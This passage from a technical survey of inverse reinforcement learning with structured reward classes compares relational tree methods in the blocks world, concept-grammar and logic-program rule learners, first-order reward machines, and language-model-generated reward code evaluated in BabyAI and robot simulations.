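As an example, call the state with a beside the tower "unfinished" and the state with a on top of it "finished", and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. Suppose that in the unfinished state the classifier scores putting a on b at 1.0 and waiting at 0.1, and that in the finished state it scores waiting at 1.5 and putting a back on the floor at 0.6. If the agent puts a on b, the score of the action is 1.0 and the best score in the next state is 1.5, so the reward sample is 1.0 − 0.9 × 1.5 = −0.35. The table gives the samples for four transitions and shows how they change when both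 scores in the finished state are shifted up or down by 0.5.

| Transition | Reward sample | Finished state's scores raised by 0.5 | Finished state's scores lowered by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished, put a on b | −0.35 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Unfinished, wait | −0.80 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Finished, wait | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Finished, put a on the floor | −0.30 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The expert's good move gets a negative reward, and the original samples show no obvious pattern. This is because a classifier only compares actions within a state, so the overall level of its scores in each state is arbitrary. Shifting that level is potential shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

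### Shaping the samples and fitting a tree

The last step of RCSI fits a single regression tree to the reward samples. A small tree can return only a few different values, so samples with many different values are hard to fit. Munzer and colleagues therefore add a shaping step to CSI. It looks for the shift $t(s)$ for each state that minimises the entropy of the reward samples, which measures how many different values occur and how evenly they are spread. Only the states in the data matter, so there are at most 501 unknowns for five blocks. A simplified version of CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, searches for good shifts by trial and error.

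In the example, the four original samples are all different, so their entropy is two bits. Raising the finished state's scores by 0.5 leaves only two values, 0.2 in the finished state and −0.8 in the unfinished one, and reduces the entropy to one bit. These values are the stack reward minus a constant. With scores from a real classifier, the values would still vary somewhat within each state.

Lowering the finished state's scores by 0.5 also gives an entropy of one bit, but the reward becomes 0.1 for doing what the expert does and −0.8 for anything else. Entropy can't distinguish a reward for having a tower from a reward for copying the expert, because it depends only on the values and not on the length of the rule needed to predict them. The difference matters when the environment changes, because a reward for copying is then no more useful than a copied policy.

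The learner TILDE builds the final tree by repeatedly splitting the data with first-order tests. Each test is a single atom with variables, and later tests on the same path can reuse those variables. Munzer and colleagues also let TILDE count matches, so it can test how many blocks are clear. They limit the tree to a depth of four, which reduces overfitting.

Klein and colleagues' theory bounds the quality of a CSI reward in terms of the classification and regression errors, but it cannot guarantee that relational trees will make these errors small. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* later used a similar method for flat states. It fixes the level of the scores with a normalisation chosen in advance, whereas RCSI searches for the level that makes the reward easiest to fit.

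### Learning from simulated experts

In their experiments, Munzer and colleagues generated all the demonstrations by computing an optimal policy for the stack or unstack reward and recording its behavior. Each expert trajectory began in a random state and ended when the expert first chose to wait. Each random trajectory was a single step from a random state. They combined the two sets for the regression so that the data included the expert waiting at the goal.

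Each random state was drawn by first picking an arrangement of towers and then assigning names to the blocks. This matters for the unstack task because uniform sampling would almost never produce the one state with every block on the floor.

To evaluate a learned reward, they computed its optimal policy and took the ratio of the true reward this policy collects to the true reward the expert collects. A ratio of 1 means the agent does as well as the expert. They averaged this ratio over 1,000 states and repeated each experiment 100 times.

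RCSI learned both rewards when it had enough data, and shaping improved the results at every data size. Munzer and colleagues used 15 expert trajectories and 300 random ones for most of the later tests.

An earlier draft of their paper, included in Inria's *Scientific report on Protocols of Natural Instruction* (2014), tested RCSI with experts that sometimes acted at random. The draft used a different boosted classifier in place of TBRIL, so its figures may not match those of the final algorithm. With a perfect expert, the ratio was 0.97 for stack and 0.98 for unstack. It fell to 0.86 and 0.84 when the expert acted at random 20% of the time, and to 0.71 and 0.49 at 50%. RCSI therefore tolerates occasional mistakes, although its classifier treats every demonstrated action as correct.

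Munzer and colleagues also printed one of the reward trees that RCSI learned for the stack task. It gives the highest reward to waiting when exactly one block is clear, which is the intended goal. But it also penalizes putting a block on the floor, especially when the tower is complete, and the true reward has no such penalty. The learned reward therefore reflects the expert's behavior as well as its goal.

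### Changing the number of blocks

The main reason to use a relational reward is that it should still work when the number of objects changes. Munzer and colleagues tested this by training with one number of blocks and testing with another. The stack reward lost almost no performance. The unstack reward did clearly worse when all the training data had the same number of blocks, whether four, five or six.

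The learned trees showed why. In most runs, RCSI had found one of two rules for the unstack task:

- The reward is high when a certain number of blocks are clear. With five-block training data, that number is five.
- The reward is high when no block rests on another block.

With five blocks, these rules pick out the same state, because all five blocks are clear only when they are all on the floor. The expert's demonstrations would be the same under either rule, so more five-block demonstrations would not help tell the rules apart.

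With six blocks, the rules give different rewards. Suppose one block sits on another and the remaining four are on the floor. Five blocks are clear, so the counting rule gives a high reward, although one move remains. If the rule requires exactly five clear blocks, the agent stops there and would even avoid the last move. If it requires at least five, stopping and finishing earn the same reward. With four blocks, the count never reaches five, so the agent never gets the high reward. The rule about blocks on blocks is right in all these cases.

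Munzer and colleagues see no reason in the data to prefer either rule, and say the choice depends on hidden assumptions in the learner. One such assumption may be the form of the tree. Counting clear blocks takes one test, whereas finding a block on another block takes two, first on(X, Y) and then whether Y is a block. For the stack task, the test "one block is clear" happens to be right for any number of blocks, which could explain why that reward transferred well.

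They addressed this by mixing demonstrations with four and five blocks. When four blocks are clear, the expert stops in the four-block world but continues in the five-block world, so the rule about blocks on blocks fits both worlds, while no single count of clear blocks does. The reward learned from the mixture transferred to six blocks. Mixing doesn't rule out every bad rule. A tree could first test the number of blocks and then use a separate count for each size, which would fit all the training data but fail with six blocks. However, TILDE picks the test that best splits the data at each step, so it is unlikely to start with the number of blocks, which alone is a poor predictor of the reward.

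### The copied policy transferred just as well

When only the number of blocks changed, the learned reward did no better than TBRIL's directly learned policy. Munzer and colleagues remark that this would be surprising in a propositional domain. But a relational policy, like a relational reward, can avoid naming particular objects. For example, the rule "put any clear block that rests on another block on the floor" works for any number of blocks and needs no planning. The transfer in this experiment is therefore evidence for using relational representations, not for learning a reward.

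Natarajan and colleagues had already found strong transfer of this kind. In their blocks world, the expert aimed to have no tower of more than three blocks. They trained TBRIL on problems with 5 to 15 blocks and tested it on problems with 25, where a policy without variables would have to represent 303,600 possible towers of four. TBRIL consistently beat a single relational tree. A boosted learner without relational tests never scored above 0.35 on their measure of agreement with the expert (1 is perfect).

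They also argue that the policy is often easier to learn than the reward. A chess player can pick up a few good openings by imitation, but working out which opening moves maximise the chance of winning is far harder. The stack task is a counterexample because its reward is a short formula and its policy is more complicated, while in unstacking both are short.

RCSI also depends on TBRIL for its first step. If TBRIL scores the wrong action highest, the reward that RCSI computes from those scores will also favour that action, unless the regression happens to smooth out the error. RCSI is therefore unlikely to beat TBRIL by much in an environment where the copied policy still works.

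### Fixing one block in place

The learned reward had a clear advantage when the dynamics changed. In this experiment, the agent learned its policy with Q-learning instead of computing it exactly as before. It started from the classifier's scores and used the learned reward as its reward signal. After 50 rounds of 1,000 interactions each, Munzer and colleagues made one block immovable, so the agent could complete a tower only by building on that block.

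RCSI's agent recovered a satisfactory policy, while TBRIL's performance stayed low. The 2014 draft reports a similar test in which one block became immovable. The copied policy started slightly higher but fell from 0.98 to 0.57, while RCSI fell only from 0.95 to 0.89.

Because RCSI had learned a reward, its agent could keep learning in the new environment, while TBRIL's could not. TBRIL could presumably also have learned a suitable policy from new demonstrations with the immovable block, but the experiment does not show how many it would have needed.

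Limiting the reward tree to a depth of two improved the results after the change. Munzer and colleagues describe this limit as a naive way to get a more general reward. The improvement is consistent with the stack tree described above. A smaller tree can encode fewer details of the expert's behaviour, such as its avoidance of the floor, and these details are the most likely to be wrong in a new environment.

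### Fifteen blocks

With fifteen blocks, computing the optimal policy for a learned reward is no longer practical. Munzer and colleagues instead checked 1,000 states to see whether every action that looked best under the learned reward was also optimal for the expert, assuming the agent follows the expert's policy afterwards. The table gives the share of states that passed.

| Method and training data | Stack | Unstack |
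|---|---|---|
| TBRIL, 15 blocks | about 0.8 | perfect |
| RCSI, 15 blocks | no more than 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| RCSI, 4 and 5 blocks, tree depth 2 | over 0.98 | over 0.98 |

Training on small problems gave better rewards for the large problem than training on the large problem itself, even with 1,000 random transitions. Munzer and colleagues explain that the Q-function for stacking fifteen blocks is very complex, so TBRIL fits it badly and the errors carry over to the reward. With four or five blocks, the Q-function is easier to fit, and the reward is the same. For unstacking, TBRIL's policy was perfect, so RCSI must have lost accuracy in the later steps.

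A reward is useful only if an agent can plan with it. Munzer and colleagues gave the rewards learned on small problems to PROST, a planner that searches ahead from the current state without listing all the others. They counted a plan as successful if it reached the goal within 40 steps and stayed there for at least four. They made ten plans for each of ten learned rewards, and more than 95% succeeded on both tasks. Neither task needs more than 14 moves with fifteen blocks, so a plan could be much longer than necessary and still succeed.

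Munzer and colleagues conclude that such results would be impossible in propositional or factored domains "even with special feature design". This claim is too strong, because a designer can supply "exactly one block is clear" as a feature. RCSI's contribution is to find this condition from demonstrations, given the predicate "clear".

The published experiments all use the blocks world, with predicates that are always correct and moves that always succeed. The 2014 draft adds a second simulated domain, in which an agent assembles a chair by joining compatible connectors. RCSI achieved a ratio of 0.97 there, with 1,000 random transitions and a tree of depth six. This test was harder in one respect, because the chair can be assembled in several equally good orders but the draft's classifier assumed that only the demonstrated action was right. Neither domain tests whether RCSI can recover what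 a person wants.

### From blocks to human-robot teams

The European project behind this work aimed to build robots that help people assemble things. For the 2014 report, Inria recorded 22 demonstrations of people assembling and disassembling objects, including a children's chair. However, the researchers proposed learning the order of the steps with the imitation learner from the draft rather than RCSI. The share of runs that produced a correct assembly plan rose from 52% with one demonstration to 88% with four.

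People and robots often act at the same time, which an ordinary relational MDP cannot describe. *Relational Activity Processes for Modeling Concurrent Cooperation* (Toussaint, Munzer and colleagues, 2016) solves this by making the activities in progress part of the state. A decision then starts or stops an activity, or lets time pass. The agents are also objects, so one rule can apply to either of a robot's hands. With this formalism, both policy learning and relational IRL can be used for teams. On a real robot, either a planner or a policy learned from demonstrations chose how to assist the human.

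Munzer's doctoral thesis, *Représentations relationnelles et apprentissage interactif pour l'apprentissage efficace du comportement coopératif* (2017), brings these projects together. It reports that an algorithm can learn a team's behaviour both as a policy and as a reward, and that relational representations let it learn from a small number of demonstrations. If the robot already knows the task, the same algorithm can be limited to learning the human operator's preferences about how to do it.

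Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes (2017), in *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, show how this works. The robot starts with the Q-function of the known task and adds a learned correction:

$$Q_{\text{full}}(s,d) = Q_{\text{task}}(s,d) + Q_{p}(s,d)$$

where $d$ is a decision by the robot or the human. They call $Q_p$ a shaping function, but it depends on the decision as well as the state, so, unlike potential shaping, it can change which decision is best. One of their two methods for learning it is TBRIL with $Q_{\text{task}}$ as the starting point. The result is not a reward. It adjusts the long-term value of each decision, and those values can change with the dynamics even if the person's preferences stay the same.

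In simulation, the robot learned that one user disliked picking up blue blocks and that another wanted an uncluttered workspace. In the blocks world, both learning methods still worked when the simulated user failed to correct 40% of the robot's wrong decisions. Preferences learned with five blocks also helped the robot learn faster after a sixth was added. In a test with a real robot and a toolbox, a person had to correct the robot 19 times during the first assembly and five times during the fourth, which began from a new starting state. Although a person gave the feedback, the researchers had specified the assembly order in advance.

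The same three researchers returned to policy learning in *Efficient behavior learning in human–robot collaboration* (2017). They chose TBRIL because they knew of no other algorithm for learning relational policies, and added a way for the robot to judge how risky a decision was. The robot trains 50 models on different parts of the data and asks for confirmation when their predictions differ too much. In simulated toolbox assembly, this cut explicit instructions from 115 to 56 but raised errors by 0.3 on average. A policy learned with five blocks was again a useful starting point for learning with six.

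### Relational imitation in 2026

More recent work has made relational imitation possible from images. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAIL, which learns to play Atari games from recordings of a human player. Natarajan, the first author of the TBRIL paper, also helped develop GRAIL. A neural network estimates the probability of ground atoms such as close(player, enemy) from the screen image. A second network, trained on eye-tracking data, predicts where the human would look, and GRAIL gives less weight to atoms about objects outside that area. It then learns weights for a set of logical rules that choose the next action.

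The table shows the average game scores of GRAIL, GRAIL without gaze data, and the best of three purely neural imitation learners.

| Game | GRAIL | Without gaze | Best neural learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,308 | 2,519 | 306 |
| Seaquest | 502 | 454 | 193 |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 24.6 | 29.7 |

Asterix scores vary widely between games, with a standard deviation of 3,766 for GRAIL, but the lead over the neural learners is still very large. In Seaquest, Prabhakar and colleagues also limited the training data to scenes with at most one object of each type, or at most two. The neural learners stayed below 200 points in both cases, while the relational learners improved considerably when they could learn from scenes with two.

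Some of this lead comes from the predicates and rules that the designers wrote by hand for each game, which the neural learners did not have. GRAIL learns from a real person, which was not tried with RCSI, and it no longer needs a perfect list of facts at each step. But it learns only a policy, so if a game's dynamics changed, the agent would have no learned reward to replan with. RCSI did better than imitation when the dynamics changed.

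## Concept languages, logic programs and code as reward classes

RCSI's trees can count clear blocks, but small regression trees are poorly suited to a task such as "take all the torches, then some bamboo, then four pieces of clay", which combines several kinds of quantity with an order. They are also poorly suited to tasks that need a rule that refers to itself or a function that reads text from a screen. A richer reward class (the set of reward functions a method can return) can include rewards for these tasks, but it also contains many more rewards that fit the same demonstrations. Every method below therefore needs something besides the demonstrations to narrow its search.

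### Concepts with quantifiers

*Generalized Inverse Planning* (Xie, Gao and Zhu, 2020) introduces Maximum Entropy Inverse Planning (MEIP), a method meant to learn a reward that still works when the objects or the transition probabilities change. The designer supplies the objects in each state, some basic predicates and numerical functions, a model of what each action does, and a grammar for building first-order concepts.

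The grammar first builds new predicates from the basic ones by negating them, joining them with "and", swapping their arguments, or following them along a chain, which turns "on" into "above". It then summarises a predicate over a group of objects with "for all", "there is" or a count (#), such as the number of clear blocks. For numerical functions, it can take the maximum, minimum or average.

To find a short list of useful concepts, MEIP groups candidate concepts by how many basic predicates and functions they contain and starts with the simplest. At each level, it keeps adding the concept that best separates the demonstrated plans from those produced by its current reward, until the improvement falls below a threshold, then moves to the next level. A complex concept replaces any simpler ones it overlaps with. This greedy search stays manageable, but it can miss two concepts that help only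 in combination.

### Matching order instead of averages

For each list of concepts, MEIP fits a function $g(s)$ that ranks states. It sums one term per concept, and each term can take a different value for each range of the concept, so four pieces of clay can rank above both three and five.

Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum-entropy IRL compare average features, which reveal little about when things happened. MEIP compares order. For a plan $\zeta$ with $m$ states, it computes the Kendall rank correlation between time and $g$:

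$$\tau(\zeta) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{j<k} \operatorname{sgn}\big(g(s_k) - g(s_j)\big)$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. If $g$ gives four successive states the values 1, 3, 2 and 4, five of the six pairs are in increasing order and one is not, so $\tau$ is 4/6, or about 0.67. A plan in which every state ranks above all earlier ones has a $\tau$ of 1.

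As in Ziebart and colleagues' model, plans with a higher score are exponentially more likely. Fitting raises $\tau$ for the demonstrations and lowers it for plans that a tree-search planner generates under the current reward. Because $\tau$ changes only in jumps, MEIP can't use its gradient and instead trains a classifier to order pairs of states correctly.

The reward for entering a state is that state's contribution to $\tau$, which comes from comparing it with every earlier state in the plan. The reward therefore depends on the history, unlike in a standard MDP. The comparisons use only the sign of the difference, so MEIP learns which of two states is better but not by how much. For example, values of 1, 2 and 3 give the same $\tau$ as 1, 2 and 100. This makes MEIP better suited to conventions about order than to trade-offs.

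### The ritual, the probability shift and the folded shirts

In the main experiment, a newcomer to a tribe watches the chief perform a ritual in three stages. The chief takes all the torches from the first stage, one or three pieces of bamboo from the second, and four pieces of clay from the third. The demonstrations include five objects of each kind, and the test includes six.

MEIP found the right concepts and transferred them to six objects. Maximum-entropy IRL did too when Xie and colleagues gave it the same concept language. Both methods had quantifiers, which therefore account for the transfer to new object counts. As in the unstack task, however, two rules fit the demonstrations equally well, "all the torches" and "five torches", so the grammar and the search presumably determined which one was chosen.

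When the environment forced the agents through the stages in sequence, both methods reproduced the chief's order perfectly. When the agents could enter the stages in any order, only MEIP kept to the chief's order, with a rank correlation of 96.03%, which means about 98% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. Matching order was thus a separate gain from having first-order concepts. A designer could also have made a standard reward depend on order by recording the completed stages in the state.

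Xie and colleagues also tested a change in transition probabilities. In a small MDP, an agent should reach a goal without first entering a bad state, and even the best action fails with probability $p$. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a reward of 1 for the goal, the penalty for the bad state must exceed 0.16 when $p$ = 0.1 and 0.48 when $p$ = 0.3. A learned penalty of 0.3 would therefore explain the demonstrations at $p$ = 0.1 but fail at $p$ = 0.3.

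This is roughly what happened to maximum-entropy IRL. Both agents behaved perfectly at $p$ = 0.1, but at $p$ = 0.3 only MEIP's agent did, and the maximum-entropy agent headed for the bad state. The two methods did about equally well below $p$ = 0.24, and neither learned anything useful above $p$ = 0.85.

Xie and colleagues argue that no reward on individual states can express this task independently of the environment. However, a penalty of 1 would work for both values of $p$ that they tested. The failure at $p$ = 0.3 therefore shows that the demonstrations did not determine the size of the penalty, and that MEIP does not require choosing one.

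In the third experiment, people gave 15 good demonstrations of folding clothes in a simulator. People usually fold in the sleeves before folding a shirt in half, although other orders can produce the same final square. A hand-designed grammar turned each image into edges and corners, and the agent had a model of how folding changes them. MEIP's reward led to sensible folds on unseen shirts and a sweater, whose outlines had different numbers of edges and corners. Xie and colleagues showed pictures of the folds but no success rate, and they assumed that perception was free of errors.

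### Recursive rules from labelled examples

MEIP's concepts summarise a group of objects, but describing a tower with a prescribed material at each level requires a condition on each block that depends on the block's height. Borys and Stepanova (2026) learn these conditions as recursive rules in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*.

Inductive logic programming searches for rules that, together with background knowledge, imply every positive example and no negative one. Borys and Stepanova use Popper, a system that proposes a set of rules, tests it on the examples and uses each failure to exclude related candidates. For instance, if a set of rules implies a negative example, Popper excludes every more general set, because those imply it too.

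In their simulated task, a robot builds towers on a 3 × 3 grid. Stone belongs at the first level, brick at the second, glass at the third and wood at the fourth. One tower must stand in the centre and the others on permitted neighbouring squares. The designers divide the learning into three targets: which material belongs at each level, what counts as a tower, and where towers may stand. After learning each target, the system adds the learned rules to its background knowledge so it can use them when learning later targets.

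Popper learns two clauses for the tower, which together amount to this definition for a list of blocks $L$ that starts at level $z$:

$$\text{tower}(L, z) \;\leftarrow\; \text{fits}(\text{first}(L), z) \,\wedge\, \big(\text{rest}(L) = \varnothing \;\vee\; \text{tower}(\text{rest}(L), z+1)\big)$$

The first block must suit its level, and whatever is above it must form a tower starting one level higher. This definition covers towers of every height, whereas a conjunction with a fixed number of variables would need a separate version for each. The robot trained on towers of two and three blocks, then had to build a four-block tower with new blocks, on squares that had been unavailable during training.

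The fourth level needs wood, which the training examples never placed there. Borys and Stepanova added the rule "wood belongs at level four" themselves, to test whether the system could use knowledge from another source. The height-four result therefore depends partly on their rule, but the rule would have been useless without a definition of a tower that extends past three levels.

On average, the system needed 243 demonstrations to recover all the rules exactly and reach the goal every time: 40 for materials, 166 for towers and 37 for locations. When Borys and Stepanova picked informative demonstrations by hand, 77 were enough. A "demonstration" is a labelled positive or negative example, and one construction can supply several. Negative examples include glass below stone, a tower on a forbidden square and a tower with an irrelevant block. A program generated them all from the correct rules,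 so the experiment tests whether Popper can recover rules the researchers already had.

### How rules differ from a numerical reward

Borys and Stepanova's learned rules define what is allowed. The goal, to build towers of certain heights, is hand-coded. A planner lists possible sequences of moves, discards those that break a rule and returns the first one that reaches the goal, without ranking the valid plans.

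A numerical reward ranks every outcome, including those that fall short of the goal. The test task has three stone blocks, three brick, two glass and one wood, exactly enough for towers of two, three and four blocks. If one glass block were missing, no plan could reach the goal. The rules alone would not favour building two correct towers over none, but a reward of 1 per correct tower would.

We could turn the rules into a reward by giving 1 when the agent reaches the goal without breaking a rule and 0 otherwise. But Popper learns from examples labelled right or wrong, while IRL methods learn from the expert's choices. These labels are more informative than demonstrations of good behaviour alone, and somebody has to provide them. They also have to be correct, because the rules must agree with every label.

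### Negative examples from what experts avoid

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, use IRL to generate the negative examples. Their method starts with an MDP that lacks the rules of the domain, and gives a reward of 1 for reaching any state in which a demonstration ended. It then repeats four steps:

1. It computes a maximum-entropy policy for the MDP with the constraints found so far.
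2. Among the state-action pairs that never occur in the demonstrations, it finds the one that this policy would visit most often, and marks it as forbidden.
3. A logic-learning system, ILASP, finds rules that allow everything in the demonstrations and exclude the forbidden pairs.
4. The method bans all other state-action pairs that break these rules.

The reasoning behind the second step is that an action is probably forbidden if it would help reach the goal but the experts never take it. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, an agent that doesn't know the rules would move the stack by putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The experts never do this. From such cases, ILASP learned a single rule that forbids putting any larger disk on any smaller one, on any peg.

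The method also learned seven rules for a junction where cars give way to the right and 13 for one with traffic lights. One of the seven is that a car must stand still when another is on its right. Another is that a car must never drive west, which is true only because the roads at that junction are one-way. The background knowledge, including the predicate for a car on the right, was written by hand. Although Baert and colleagues aim to learn social norms from people, the demonstrations came from a traffic simulator's control algorithms.

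An action can also be missing from the demonstrations by chance. *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (Baert, 2025) gives the example of a data set in which the light was always green. From this data, the system might learn a rule that a car may never be in front of a red light, which would forbid stopping there as well as driving through. Generalising from one forbidden pair to a rule reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but spreads such mistakes to many states. In the experiments, such mistakes became less common with more demonstrations.

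Hard constraints cannot represent norms that other norms sometimes override, as when a driver leaves the lane to keep clear of a cyclist. *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) therefore learns first-order constraints by inductive logic programming and attaches weights to them. If breaking a constraint reduces the reward by that constraint's weight, the result is again a lifted reward.

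### First-order reward machines

ILASP can also learn rewards that depend on the order of events. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) uses it to learn reward machines with first-order formulas on their transitions. Reward machines are small automata that track which parts of a task are complete.

Suppose an agent has to visit every yellow checkpoint in a grid and then the goal. An ordinary reward machine refers to each checkpoint individually and has to track which ones the agent has visited, which gives four combinations for two checkpoints and 64 for six. A first-order reward machine needs only one transition, labelled "all yellow checkpoints visited". The information about individual checkpoints moves into a buffer of past observations, and the agent's state gains one yes-or-no entry for each yellow checkpoint.

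The smaller machine is easier to learn. The first-order learner succeeded on a task that combined "any blue checkpoint", "all yellow checkpoints" and one particular checkpoint, while the ordinary learner ran out of time. Ardon and colleagues also took a machine learned with two yellow checkpoints and reused it in grids with four and six. The agent had to retrain its policy for visiting the yellow checkpoints, but this was considerably faster than learning from scratch.

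In FORM, the agent learns the reward machine from its own attempts while receiving the task's reward, so this is not IRL. The agent can see which attempts succeeded and only has to work out why. FORM is therefore evidence that first-order reward machines are compact and reusable, but not that they can be learned from demonstrations alone.

### Reward code from a language model

All the languages described so far need a designer to choose the predicates. A general-purpose programming language avoids this, since a program can compute its own features. But there are far too many possible programs to search without strong guidance, which language models can now provide.

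Most such systems start from a description of the task. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) treats Eureka as the standard example. In Eureka, a language model reads the environment's source code and a task description, writes a reward function, and revises it using the training results. Eureka's rewards outperformed human experts' on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, also generate reward programs from goals in ordinary language. These systems translate a known goal into code, whereas an IRL method has to infer the goal from behaviour.

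*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this second problem. It starts with trajectories from an expert and from an untrained agent. The language model receives some of the expert's states and writes an initial set of Python reward functions, which an evolutionary search then improves. In each round, the search picks functions with a probability that increases with their score, and gives the language model their code along with some states that they scored wrongly. The model writes a corrected version, and the search keeps the 20 best functions. It runs for up to 100 rounds.

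A function's score comes from adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method that splits what it learns into a reward and a shaping term. For a reward $r$, the score is

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D_r\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}\big[\log (1 - D_r)\big], \qquad D_r = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $D_r$ acts as the probability that a state came from the expert. The score is high when expert states have high rewards and the other states have low ones. AIRL would adjust a neural network by following the gradient of this score, which isn't possible for ordinary code, hence the evolutionary search. Sapora and colleagues chose the score to obtain transferable rewards, but it leaves out AIRL's separate shaping term, on which AIRL's guarantee depends.

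In one printed example, an early version of the code gives full reward whenever the agent is within one cell of its target. A later version requires the target to be directly in front of the agent and corrects the numbers that stand for some objects and colours.

### GRACE in BabyAI

BabyAI is a collection of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues used 17 public levels and three new ones, with demonstrations from a program that solves the levels optimally. They compared GRACE with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which uses a neural network. The table gives the success rates of the resulting policies and of agents trained on the true reward. All used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO.

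| Level | True reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open a door identified by its location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sort two balls by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
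| One reward for many levels | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

With a single reward for many levels, GRACE's agent succeeded 92% of the time, while GAIL's succeeded 31% of the time despite having 250 times as many demonstrations per level. With only eight demonstrations per level, GAIL's success rate was near zero on most levels.

GRACE and GAIL also differed in their inputs, so the comparison is not only between code and a neural network. GRACE's functions read a symbolic grid that lists the type and colour of the object in each cell, while GAIL's reward model had to recognise the objects in an image. Both methods used only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example, because an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds. Each learner was therefore given the success states and only had to find what they had in common.

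In one case, training with GRACE's reward function worked much better than training with the true reward. The true reward is given only for success, which an exploring agent may rarely reach. GRACE's functions can also reward progress, such as getting closer to the target, which makes learning easier.

### Perfect separation and a weaker policy

For every BabyAI level, GRACE found a reward that scored all the expert states in the test data above all the negative ones. On the matching-door level, however, the agent trained on GRACE's reward succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the agent trained on the true reward. For several reasons, a reward can separate expert states from negative ones and still train an agent poorly.

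The test covers only states in the data. The negative examples came from an untrained agent, which will seldom open the wrong door. If none of them contains an open door of the wrong colour, a reward for opening any door separates the two sets perfectly, and an agent trained on it will often open the wrong one. Sapora and colleagues don't give a cause for the gap on this level, but they report similar errors on other tasks. For opening two doors in order, GRACE often proposed rewards that didn't depend on the order. For sorting balls by colour, some rewards didn't depend on where the agent put the balls.

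Adding the trained agent's own behaviour to the negative examples would expose such errors. GRACE has a step for this, which Sapora and colleagues used ten times per task in their robot simulations. They left it out in BabyAI because they judged it unnecessary, but the matching-door result suggests it might have helped.

Separation also does not account for the size of the rewards. In the printed BabyAI function, an agent gets 100 when it faces its target and otherwise gets $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is its distance from the target. An agent that stands beside the target without facing it gets 0.5 per step, or about 48 over a 100-step episode with a discount factor of 0.999. Success gives 100 and ends the episode, so it is the better choice. If success gave only 10, every successful state would still have a higher reward than every other state, but the agent would do better to stand beside the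 target until the episode timed out. The distance-based rewards are not potential-based shaping, so they can change the optimal policy.

Even a reward with the right optimal policy can be hard to learn from. On the two-door level, one of GRACE's early rewards left the agent stuck partway. Sapora and colleagues then gave the language model complete expert trajectories and asked for a reward that rises steadily along them, which fixed the problem. MEIP fits its ranking function to nearly the same requirement from the start. In both cases, as in RCSI's stack tree, the resulting reward reflects the expert's route as well as the goal.

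A low success rate doesn't always mean the reward is bad, either. On the other two new levels, PPO almost never succeeded even with the true reward, so those levels provide hardly any information about GRACE.

### What the language model already knows

Many Python programs can fit the same eight demonstrations, which would not normally be enough to single one out, so the choice among them also depends on the language model. Sapora and colleagues used GPT-4o, and in the robot simulations they also tried Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller model with downloadable weights.

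Some of this knowledge is about the tasks people usually set. The reward function also receives the instruction, for example "the red ball", and the code printed in the paper searches it for the names of objects and colours. Sapora and colleagues write that GRACE needs no description of the task, but such an instruction is close to one. The prompt also specifies that the code should work for different positions and orientations. MEIP is biased towards concepts with few predicates and RCSI limits the depth of its trees, whereas GRACE relies on the preference for reasonable rewards that the language model has learned. That preference is not written down, so it is harder to predict when it will be wrong.

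The experiment with Android phones depends heavily on such knowledge. Its demonstrations come from people doing assigned tasks in the Clock app, with 12 for setting a timer and eight for each of two stopwatch tasks. Most negative examples come from other apps, so a function could separate those from the demonstrations just by recognising the Clock app. The language model could also select which demonstrated screens mattered for completing the task. The printed reward for setting a timer reads the requested duration from the instruction, gives partial credit for each correct digit and returns 100 when the display matches. A person would write something similar from the instruction "set a timer for six hours", without any demonstrations.

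The language model can use less prior knowledge in the robot simulations because the states are unlabelled lists of numbers. It wrote code to compare the statistics of expert and non-expert states, and turned the differences into bonuses and penalties. For a one-legged hopping robot, the resulting reward is a sum of these terms over numbered sensor readings, with no objects or relations. The method worked well on the hopper, whose average return was 2,143 with GPT-4o and 2,106 with Qwen3-Coder-30B, compared with 2,212 for the true reward and 2,056 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid, whose states are much longer lists, the two language models reached 5,809 and 5,921, while GAIL reached 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models have trouble reasoning about such long lists of numbers.

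BabyAI's code is public, so GPT-4o may have seen the levels or their reward functions during training. Sapora and colleagues designed the three new levels to address this. On 14 of the 17 public levels, agents trained on GRACE's rewards did at least as well as those trained on the true reward, and on the other three they were at most 0.08 behind. The true reward produced a good policy on only one of the new levels, the matching-door level, where GRACE's success rate was less than half as high. Familiarity with the public levels could explain this gap, but the matching-door task is also harder to describe in code, and one level is too little to tell. Scrambling the numbers that stand for objects and colours, and withholding the instruction, would test more directly how much GRACE learns from the demonstrations.

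## What demonstrations leave undetermined inside a structured class

The case for restricting an IRL method to a structured class of rewards has three premises:

1. Many different rewards explain the same behaviour.
2. A structured class contains few of them.
3. The expert's true reward is in the class.

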